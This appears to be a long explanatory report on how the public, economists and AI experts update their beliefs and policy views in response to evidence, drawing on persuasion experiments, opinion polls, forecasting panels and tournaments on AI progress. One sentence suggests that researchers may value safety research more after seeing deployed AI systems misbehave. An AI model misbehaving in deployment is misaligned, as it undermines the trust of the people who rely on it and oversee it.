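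When a technology breaks down but its safeguards hold, the breakdown is evidence that the technology is unsafe, and the safeguards' success is evidence that it is safe. In a hypothetical case, a safe technology has a 5% chance of breaking down in a given year and safeguards that contain 99% of breakdowns, while an unsafe one has a 20% chance and safeguards that contain 60%. The probability of a contained breakdown is then about 5% if the technology is safe and 12% if it is unsafe. Someone who was 50% sure the technology was safe should become about 29% sure after a contained breakdown. Someone who considers only the safeguards will become 62% sure, and someone who considers only the breakdown will become 20% sure.

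Still, emphasizing one fact is sometimes reasonable. A supporter who already thought that safe and unsafe technologies break down equally often would learn only from the safeguards' success. An opponent who already thought that safeguards catch most failures even in dangerous technologies would learn only from the breakdown. As with the age of the chips, these assumptions justify the emphasis only if people held them before the news.

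### The search for backfire

Some researchers have reported that unwelcome evidence strengthens people's existing views, an effect called backfire or backlash. The best-known case comes from Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2010), who gave people mock news articles containing a misleading claim and added a correction to some of them. One article repeated the claim that President George W. Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue. According to *Does truth matter to voters?* (Aird, Ecker and colleagues, 2018), the most right-wing participants believed the claim more strongly after reading that it was false.

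Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then ran 36 versions of this design on a range of issues. Guess and Coppock report that Wood and Porter found backfire in only one, and failed to reproduce the original backfire on weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. One backfire effect, on what people intend to do, has been replicated. Nyhan and colleagues found that correcting a false belief about vaccines made people who already disliked vaccines less willing to have one, and Nyhan and Reifler found the same effect again.

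Guess and Coppock looked for backfire in two more experiments. In June 2016, soon after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, they showed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans graphs from an invented study of gun laws. Some people saw graphs linking strict laws to less gun violence, some saw graphs linking them to more, and a control group saw neither. The graphs had almost no effect on an index of opinions about specific gun policies. Among people who had favoured stricter gun laws, the graphs linking strict laws to more violence cut support for stricter laws in general by seven or eight percentage points, while opponents' views barely changed.

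The other experiment, with 1,169 participants, used videos about the minimum wage. People who watched two videos in favour of raising it preferred a higher minimum wage than those who watched one on each side. The difference was $1.40 an hour among people who already wanted a high minimum wage and about $0.60 among those who wanted a low one, although the second estimate is uncertain. Two videos against raising it lowered the preferred wage by $1.70 and $0.70 respectively. The videos did change a policy preference, possibly in part because they mentioned particular wages that participants could repeat.

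Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant at the 5% level. But these estimates are averages, which can hide a minority whose views moved away from the evidence. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that their method could demonstrate such backfire but not rule it out. Two of the three samples came from an online marketplace for paid tasks, whose workers tend to be younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general.

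Alexander Coppock's later book, *Persuasion in Parallel*, draws on original persuasion experiments, replications and reanalyses to argue more broadly that people on opposite sides of an issue tend to move in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they see the same information. The gap between them stays about as wide as before, so an observer who hears only that they still disagree could easily conclude that neither side changed its views.

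### What people expect and what they want

Even if backfire is rare, people may still give too little weight to evidence they dislike. According to one influential theory, careful thought makes this worse, because people use their reasoning skills to defend their political group's beliefs. In the United States, Republicans and Democrats who score well on tests of reasoning differ more over climate change than those who score badly, as the theory predicts.

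Bago and colleagues tested the theory by limiting how much some participants could think. Their American participants read six short arguments, half for and half against the view that humans are warming the climate, and said how much they agreed with each. Some could take as long as they liked, while the others had 28 seconds per argument and had to remember a pattern of dots as they read. The researchers also asked participants what they believed about climate change.

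People who had time to think judged the arguments more in line with what they already believed about the climate. Once the researchers accounted for those beliefs, having time to think did not increase the influence of party on their judgements. This counts against the idea that people reason mainly to defend their party's position, but it does not show that the participants reasoned well. As Bago and colleagues point out, accurate reasoning and motivated reasoning can both bring people's judgements of arguments closer to their prior beliefs. The experiment also measured how much participants agreed with the arguments, not whether the arguments changed their minds about the climate.

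Many supporters of Donald Trump expected Hillary Clinton to win the 2016 American presidential election, which let researchers separate people's prior beliefs from their wishes. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, recruited 900 Americans online before the vote and analyzed data from 811. About half wanted one candidate to win but expected the other to. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to be told that the polls pointed either to the candidate they expected to win or to the other one, then measured their expectations again.

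People moved further towards the polling evidence when it favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not they had expected that candidate to win. Tappin and colleagues call this desirability bias. The effect was modest, accounting for about 4% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis did not explain. The researchers found little sign of a separate confirmation bias. People moved more when the polls contradicted their expectations, but many had started out almost certain and so had little room to become more confident. Among the 370 participants who began with less confidence, the median shift was 3.1 points on a 100-point scale for welcome evidence and 0.7 points for unwelcome evidence. For the same group, it was 2.0 points when the evidence contradicted their expectations and 1.8 points when it confirmed them.

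This experiment is good evidence that the motive term in Thaler's equation is real, because it concerned a question of fact and separated what people expected from what they hoped for. A rational explanation is possible but strained, because it requires each side to have believed that pollsters leaned towards the other. Trump supporters who thought that pollsters favoured Clinton had good reason to discount a poll showing her ahead and to take a poll showing him ahead very seriously. But Clinton supporters showed a similar bias once the researchers excluded people who began nearly certain.

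Applied to AI, the result suggests that people's hopes would distort how they interpret the news even where their forecasts did not. The participants were ordinary internet users judging polls, so it is unknown whether the bias is as strong among professional analysts.

### Facts that change and attitudes that do not

Experiments on political fact-checking have found that people can correct a factual belief without changing the attitude that seems to rest on it. During the 2016 campaign, Briony Swire and colleagues showed Americans four accurate and four inaccurate statements by Trump, and then told them which were which. Both his supporters and his opponents came to believe the accurate statements more and the false ones less, but their feelings towards him and their intention to vote for him did not change. Prike, Reason and colleagues (2023) report in *Would I lie to you?* that Nyhan,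 Porter, Reifler and Wood also found that participants accepted the corrections and carried on supporting the candidate.

Aird and colleagues consider several explanations. Voters may not care much whether a politician tells the truth, or the four confirmed statements may have made up for the four corrected ones. Supporters may also have expected him to be wrong now and then, and so learned nothing new about him from four errors. The last two explanations imply that more unfavourable evidence would have had an effect, and Aird and colleagues tested this on 370 Australians.

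Participants read statements by either Bill Shorten or Malcolm Turnbull, who led Australia's two main parties. One of Shorten's false statements was that nine in ten Australians spend more than 90 minutes a day commuting, when fewer than two in ten do. Some participants saw four false and four true statements, while others saw four false and one true. Fact-checks of the statements changed beliefs in both groups, but support for the politician fell only in the group that saw mostly false statements. The effects were similar for participants on the left and the right.

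Swire-Thompson and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment in the United States, with statements by Trump and Bernie Sanders. Seeing mostly false statements reduced participants' support even for a politician they favoured, but only slightly. The effect in Australia was six times as large. In Britain, Prike and colleagues ran two experiments, with final samples of 248 and 222 people. Fact-checks lowered participants' support for politicians of their own party, whether or not false statements outnumbered true ones. The gap between belief and attitude therefore depends on the country and on how much evidence people see. In all three countries, people accepted the corrections more readily than they changed their support for politicians.

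Support for a politician is not a policy view, and loyalty to a person may be harder to shift than an opinion about a law. But Guess and Coppock measured both a belief and a policy view in the death penalty experiment. Reading two studies in favour of deterrence instead of two against it had these effects, in points on a seven-point scale:

| | Belief that the death penalty reduces crime | Support for the death penalty |
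|---|---|---|
| Supporters | +0.96 | +0.68 |
| Opponents | +1.02 | +0.23 |

The evidence changed opponents' beliefs as much as supporters', but it had about a third as much effect on opponents' policy views, and their shift in support is too small to distinguish from chance. One likely reason is that many opponents object to executions on moral grounds, so evidence about deterrence would not change their minds about the policy. Supporters who rely on deterrence have more reason to change their view when it comes into doubt. Their support fell by about a third of a point for each unfavourable study and hardly rose for each favourable one.

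The opponents may have been reasonable, just as someone can reasonably think AI is advancing faster than expected and still oppose licensing its developers. The result is a problem for campaigners who expect a new fact to win a policy argument, because people may accept the fact without changing their views on the policy.

### Forecasts and stories about automation

Most experiments that gave people forecasts of jobs lost to automation and AI changed their beliefs somewhat but hardly changed their policy preferences.

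Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran three experiments for a paper called *No Rage Against the Machines*. Americans often blame trade and immigration for lost jobs, and Zhang tested whether telling them about the threat from automation would change their minds. The information corrected participants' views of how much automation threatens American jobs. But in all three studies they still opposed trade and immigration, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). They also became no more willing to support policies that prepare workers for new technology, Zhang told Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019). People can oppose immigration for reasons other than jobs, which would explain the first result, but not why they were no more willing to help workers adapt.

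In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit gave Americans a story about automation and found no increase in their support for government intervention, partly because of their views on fairness.

Zhang returned to the question in an experiment with Anil Menon. Its subject was close to AI timelines, or estimates of when AI will reach some high level of ability. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups each read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs, from software engineering to nursing, by a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060). A fourth group read no forecast. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the forecasts, taken together, made people slightly more worried about unemployment. Their support for retraining, a universal basic income and other government responses stayed essentially the same.

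The date made little difference. Of the three forecasts, only the most distant raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount, perhaps because participants found 2060 easier to believe. If they doubted the 2026 forecast, they had little reason to want new programmes, whatever their views on policy. The experiment did not test how credible they found it. Participants also gave their views only once, minutes after reading a paragraph, which is quite different from watching AI systems take over tasks for two years.

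An unchanged average can also hide people moving in opposite directions. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings on how automation is likely to affect jobs. Most participants had seen automation as a major threat to employment, and the information made them less concerned. It also changed what they wanted the government to do, but in opposite directions depending on what they had believed about the future of work. In Coppock's parallel movement, by contrast, both sides shift the same way. Participants with different expectations may have been surprised by different parts of the same findings.

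### Political messages about AI

Messages that praise or criticize AI have moved policy preferences more reliably than bare forecasts have. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some members of a representative sample of 2,142 Americans a positive message about AI's effects on the environment and others a negative one. The positive message made people more optimistic about AI's environmental impact, lowered their support for regulation and raised their support for subsidies to help people adopt AI.

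Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic statement in which an imaginary politician said that automation and AI would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised to promote these technologies. Others read a pessimistic statement in which the politician promised to protect workers, or a balanced one in which the politician promised to do both. A control group read no statement.

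In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. When giving their reasons, people who had read the pessimistic statement were also 12 points more likely to mention job losses, and those who had read the optimistic one were about 3 points less likely.

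The results for specific policies were less clear. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. Since support rose whichever way the statement leaned, the increase is unlikely to come from the beliefs that the statements changed. Perhaps any discussion of AI made people feel that the government should do something. The clearest difference was in support for a tax on robots, which was higher among people who had read the pessimistic statement than among those who had read the optimistic one.

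The statements moved people's opinions closer together rather than further apart, because people responded more to the statement that went against their initial view of the technology. Few people acted on their opinions, however. About 43% of all participants said they would sign an online petition on the subject, but only about 3% did. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced the share who said they would sign by about three percentage points.

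These were political speeches rather than news, and each paired a claim about the economy with a recommended policy. Participants may have adopted the recommendation without changing their beliefs about AI, and the researchers asked their main questions about those beliefs before showing the statements. The pessimistic message also did not surprise most people, since 66% of the control group already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. It may have reminded participants of a worry they already had.

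### Evidence from people's own jobs

Unlike a forecast or speech, an AI release lets people see what the system does. In the nearest experimental equivalent, Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task in their occupation. Battiston and colleagues report that the videos affected support for policies that restrict the technology, such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not support for ordinary redistribution.

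Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) had found a similar division in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*. People who worried about technology at work wanted the government to slow it down, but showed little sign of wanting more compensation for workers who lost out. In both cases, concern about a technology affected people's views on controlling it but not their views on the welfare state. People with settled opinions about taxes and benefits can fit a new threat into them, but many people have never had to form an opinion about AI regulation.

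## Surveys of the public and of experts before and after AI advances

Most experiments measure opinions minutes after people read something. Surveys that repeat a question over several years show how opinion changes while people live through real AI releases, though they cannot isolate the effect of any one release. Some of these surveys ask what people expect AI to do, and others ask what they want governments and companies to do about it. Readers can easily mistake a change in expectations for a change in policy views.

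### Public concern and support for rules

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

| Pew survey | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
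| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |

The December 2022 survey took place about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, before most people had tried it. Concern then rose by 14 points in less than eight months. Over the next two years, companies released far more capable models, including DeepSeek's R1, but the figures hardly moved. The public may have reacted to the arrival of chatbots or to the warnings about AI that many researchers signed in the spring of 2023, but the polls cannot separate these two effects.

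Trends in public opinion about AI vary with the wording of the question. Gallup and Bentley University asked Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The share choosing more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. Concern about a technology evidently differs from a judgement of its effects so far, and neither is a view about policy.

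Support for rules was already high before the well-known chatbots existed. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans, and 82% agreed that robots and AI need careful management. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down. The questions differ too much to show a trend, but when four in five people already want oversight, a surprising new model cannot add many more supporters.

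Poll results on regulation are also easy to misread. In the summer of 2023, 67% of Americans who had heard of ChatGPT told Pew they worried more that the government would do too little to regulate chatbots than that it would go too far. A year later, 58% of all adults said the same about AI in general. The nine-point difference doesn't show that support for regulation fell, because the two questions went to different groups, covered different technologies, and only the 2024 one let people say they were unsure. In 2024, 21% worried more about too much regulation, so among people who picked a side, about 73% worried more about too little.

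### Researchers' timelines and their priorities

AI researchers have answered similar questions about AI timelines since 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by about 2061.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late 2019 survey that recontacted people from the 2016 survey and added new respondents. Between the surveys, a computer program beat the world's best players of the board game Go, and language models improved sharply. The overall forecast barely changed, with a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. Forecasts for particular tasks did shift, and the 2019 respondents appeared more optimistic that AI would soon assemble any LEGO set or compose a Top 40 song.

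Researchers' timelines then shortened abruptly. AI Impacts, the research group that Grace leads, surveyed researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date by which they gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of being able to fully automate every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116.

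The 2023 survey's forecasts for tasks and for occupations are 69 years apart, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. The wording of the question therefore made about five times as much difference to the forecast as a year that included the release of ChatGPT. This is a good reason to compare answers only when the questions were identical, and to treat a forecast of any particular year with caution. The surveys also did not follow the same people, so part of the change between them could come from who replied.

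AI Impacts also asked a question closer to policy, about how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with its current level. The share of researchers answering "more" or "much more" rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, although their timelines had hardly changed. In 2023, after timelines had shortened by 13 years, the share was 70%. Researchers may have given safety research higher priority in response to something other than timelines, such as seeing deployed systems misbehave or hearing more colleagues take the risks seriously.

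### The same experts nine months apart

In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month for three years, the panel puts new questions to computer scientists, economists, people who work at AI companies and AI policy researchers. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Because LEAP follows the same people, it can show who changed their minds and by how much.

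In its first wave, the panel forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for something comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives an average level for each person.

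The panel answered the question again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

| | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
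| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to everyone shifting 20 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 8. That is a noticeable change for nine months of news, but not a complete change of view. Superforecasters began more sceptical than the experts and moved twice as far, which cut the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17. The gap between the experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

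Individual answers varied more than the averages suggest. Over the nine months, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than a level, and 11% fell by more than a level. Some probably read the same news differently, and some probably just gave a different answer to a hard question on a different day. To measure how much of the movement was noise, the institute would have to repeat the question after an interval too short for any real news.

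Among experts who answered twice, the share who thought level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. That rise can exaggerate how far people moved, and it sounds much larger than the shift of 0.20, because a tiny revision can change which level a person thinks most likely. For example, someone who gives 35% to level 7 and 34% to level 8 would switch after moving one percentage point from level 7 to level 8.

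The scale measures how large people expect AI's impact to be, not whether they expect it to be good or bad. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI to be positive for the United States over the next 20 years. A rise on the scale could lead some people to want faster deployment and others to want tighter rules.

### What the scenario question measured

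In the first wave, LEAP also described three possible levels of AI ability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days, and driverless taxis can go wherever a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, no human freelance programmer can outperform AI, which can also write a prize-worthy novel and run companies at the level of a highly competent chief executive.

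Critics objected in November 2025 that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did not expect comparable household robots until 2032. The critics also said that forecasters who expected AI to stall had no option that matched their view, and that the labels "slow" and "rapid" might have nudged people towards the middle. A member of the institute's team replied that participants were choosing the scenario that best matched the future, so "slow" also covered anything slower. They added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, and that describing more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey.

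A second objection, which was harder to answer, was that LEAP had asked participants what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that moderate progress will be the most popular choice, and expects about half of the panel to choose it. The forecaster should answer 50%, which readers would then mistake for the forecaster's probability of moderate progress. Similarly, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

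The institute accepted this and revised its report by early December 2025. It had originally written that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, and it changed this to say that the average expert thought 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The correction matters for using the panel to measure updating, because Bayes' rule applies to probabilities and doesn't directly determine how a predicted vote share should change. The ten-level question avoids this problem because participants gave a probability for each level.

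### A survey of economists

The same three scenarios appear in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of what experts disagree about. The researchers ran their survey between October 2025 and February 2026. They invited 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished, and kept the 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 from policy research organizations who met their criteria. They also recruited 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

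The response rate was low, at about 3%, and people willing to spend a working day on the economics of AI are probably unusual. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented participants to correct for experience and location, but this changed the results only modestly. They had also hoped to include about 50 very well-known economists but recruited only two.

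Participants gave the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of an expert panel in 2030, which avoids the confusion between vote shares and probabilities. But they first saw the average vote shares that LEAP's experts had predicted, and may have stayed close to them. On average, the economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. They then forecast the economy, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario in turn, which is called a conditional forecast.

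The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year around 2030 and again around 2050, close to its recent rate of 2.4%. Under rapid AI progress, the forecasts rose to 3.3% and 3.5%. The median economist also expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050 under rapid progress, partly because the population is ageing. The AI experts expected growth of 5.3% by 2050 under rapid progress. No group's median came close to the 30% growth that some writers have discussed.

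### Two forecasters and four kinds of variance

Do economists differ about growth because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects? Karger and colleagues answer this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, which measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
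|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

Both are uncertain about growth even within a scenario, with a standard deviation, or typical error, of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 points if it is not.

The method pools the two sets of beliefs. The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. Expected growth in that case is 7.6%, which is nearer to A's figure because A gave the scenario four times as much probability. Expected growth otherwise is 2.24%. The total variance is about 6.05, and it comes from four sources:

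| Source of variance | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.74 | 78% |
| The forecasters give rapid progress different probabilities | 0.65 | 11% |
| Each forecaster is unsure about growth within a scenario | 0.47 | 8% |
| The forecasters expect different growth within the same scenario | 0.19 | 3% |

Only the rows that compare the forecasters measure disagreement. If both forecasters used the pooled growth figures but kept their own probabilities, A would expect growth of 4.38% and B 2.78%. Each is 0.80 points from the midpoint, and squaring that gives about 0.65, which is the disagreement due to the pace of progress. Disagreement about effects adds only 0.19, mostly because A expects two points more growth than B under rapid progress. These two forecasters would therefore settle most of their dispute if they learned how good AI will be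 in 2030.

Real economists show the opposite pattern. The table shows the share of the total variance in their forecasts that comes from each kind of disagreement. The rest comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty.

| Economists' forecast | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about pace |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | 11.6% | 0.2% |
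| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, 2030 | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, 2050 | 19.0% | 0.1% |

AI experts, superforecasters and the public show the same pattern. In the AI experts' forecasts of the labour force in 2050, disagreement about AI's effects accounts for 61.7% of the variance, and disagreement about the pace of AI progress accounts for 0.7%.

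Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a widely read post on an economics blog, quoted a social media thread that wrongly attributed 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities. That figure is roughly the variance between scenarios for growth in 2030, and nearly all of it comes from individual economists being unsure which scenario will happen. Only 0.3% comes from disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen.

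Economists disagree about the pace of progress. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because most expect even rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. If probabilities typically differ from the average by ten points, and the scenarios differ by one point of growth, the typical effect on a forecast is 0.1 points. The square of that, 0.01, is less than half a percent of the total variance of 2.2. In the imaginary example, the scenarios differed by more than five points of growth, so similar disagreement mattered far more.

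Splitting the economists by how likely they thought rapid progress was gives similar results. Those who gave it an above-median probability expected growth of 2.6% around 2030, compared with 2.2% for the rest. When both groups assumed rapid progress, the group that thought it less likely forecast slightly higher growth, at 3.5% against 3.3%. Beliefs about the different effects of rapid progress were more closely related to each other. Economists who expected growth of at least 5% under rapid progress thought that 46.6% of adults would be in the labour force by 2050 in that scenario, while the others expected 58%.

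### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

In October 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham reviewed published forecasts of AI's effect on growth and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters mostly agree on how AI would spread and replace human work if it were capable enough, but disagree on whether such AI will arrive. For example, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, while Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who review models of explosive growth, consider a largely different technology, AI that can automate both production and research.

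Impressive new models should gradually bring forecasters together if Cunningham is right, because they would settle the main point in dispute. But if Karger and colleagues are right, forecasters could see AI reach the rapid scenario and still disagree about jobs and growth.

Karger and colleagues have more direct evidence than Cunningham, because they asked the same people about both the technology and its effects, while Cunningham had to work out what each forecaster assumed about AI. The podcast guests that Koçak and colleagues studied also disagreed more about cause and effect than about forecasts, at least on the risk to human survival.

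But the survey may understate disagreement about AI. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one person may have imagined AI that barely fit the description and another something far more powerful. Their different growth forecasts would then count as disagreement about AI's effects. The scenarios also combine mental and physical abilities. Karger and colleagues acknowledge both problems but think they are small, because participants who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

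The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement among economists about which of the two is more likely counts as disagreement about effects. A rough estimate from the economists' median forecasts suggests that this accounts for one or two of the 16.1 percentage points for growth in 2030, too little to change the result.

A more serious limit is that few participants held the extreme views common among people who expect AI to transform the economy within a decade. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to past growth. Cunningham's diagnosis could be right about the public argument between technologists and sceptics, while Karger and colleagues are right about economists. In that case, most economists would have little reason to revise their growth forecasts after a surprising model, but an economist who expects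 growth of 20% if AI can do all human work would have strong reason to do so.

In February 2026, LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the survey. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main study, but expected the same 2.5% growth around 2030. The two samples contained different people, so the higher probability may not mean anyone changed their mind. Even if some did, making rapid progress ten percentage points more likely should raise the growth forecast by only about 0.1 points if rapid progress adds about one point to growth, so the unchanged forecast isn't a sign of stubbornness.

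### Policy preferences

Karger and colleagues also asked whether the United States should adopt each of six policies. The table shows the share of each group in favour of each policy and the group's median probability of rapid progress.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chance of rapid progress* | 10% | 15% | 10% | 19% |
| Retraining for displaced workers | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
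| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Large federal programme to speed up AI | 55.8% | 34.6% | 21.1% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy electricity use for AI | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed government job | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

The public gave rapid progress the highest probability and was keenest on guaranteed jobs, basic income and the tax, but the differences in belief look too small to explain the differences in policy views. Suppose the probability of rapid progress at which people would support a job guarantee varied evenly between 0 and 100%, as in the earlier example of a security measure. A rise in that probability from 10% to 19% would then increase support by only nine percentage points, whereas the actual gap between economists and the public is 43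 points.

Economists and superforecasters gave the same median probability of rapid AI progress, but economists were more than twice as likely to support the federal AI programme. The groups differ in income, training and probably politics, any of which could affect their support more than their beliefs about AI do.

The economists' views on the policies were also only loosely related to their own forecasts of the policies' effects. They expected a job guarantee to bring more people into the labour force than any of the other five policies, but supported it least. Many thought the jobs would be unproductive. Most supported better unemployment insurance even though they expected it to have no effect on growth or the size of the labour force, some because they valued social stability. A new AI model would not change these reasons for opposing or supporting a policy.

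Participants stated their support for each policy without assuming any scenario, so the percentages do not show who would change their position if AI advanced rapidly. Their written comments suggest that some would. One economist argued that society would be much richer after rapid progress, so a payment of $1,000 a month would do less to discourage work. Others doubted that retraining could keep up with machines that learn new jobs faster than people do. A future survey would need to ask about each policy separately under slow, moderate and rapid progress to find out how many people's views depend on the pace of AI.

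## Forecasting tournaments: missed forecasts and failed persuasion

Few surveys of people's expectations check later who was right, but forecasting tournaments do. Participants give probabilities for events with clear outcomes, and the organizers score the forecasts afterwards, which shows how much an advance in AI should have surprised each participant. Some tournaments also have participants argue with each other and then forecast again, which tests whether argument changes their minds.

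### How far the forecasts missed

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI benchmarks (standard tests). One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected the top score to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%, roughly what they had expected for 2025. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge, but overestimated progress in making image classifiers resist deliberately altered images.

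The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what then happened in AI:

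| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. Experts gave the Olympiad gold 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, so a reader who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should now put about 79% of that trust in the experts.

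This advantage did not extend to other technologies. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and the experts were again further off. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Neither group's members, taken individually, beat either of two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed no change. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

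A survey for 2025 by the website AI Digest drew 421 forecasters with a very different outlook. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | At the time of the survey | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
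|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
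| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

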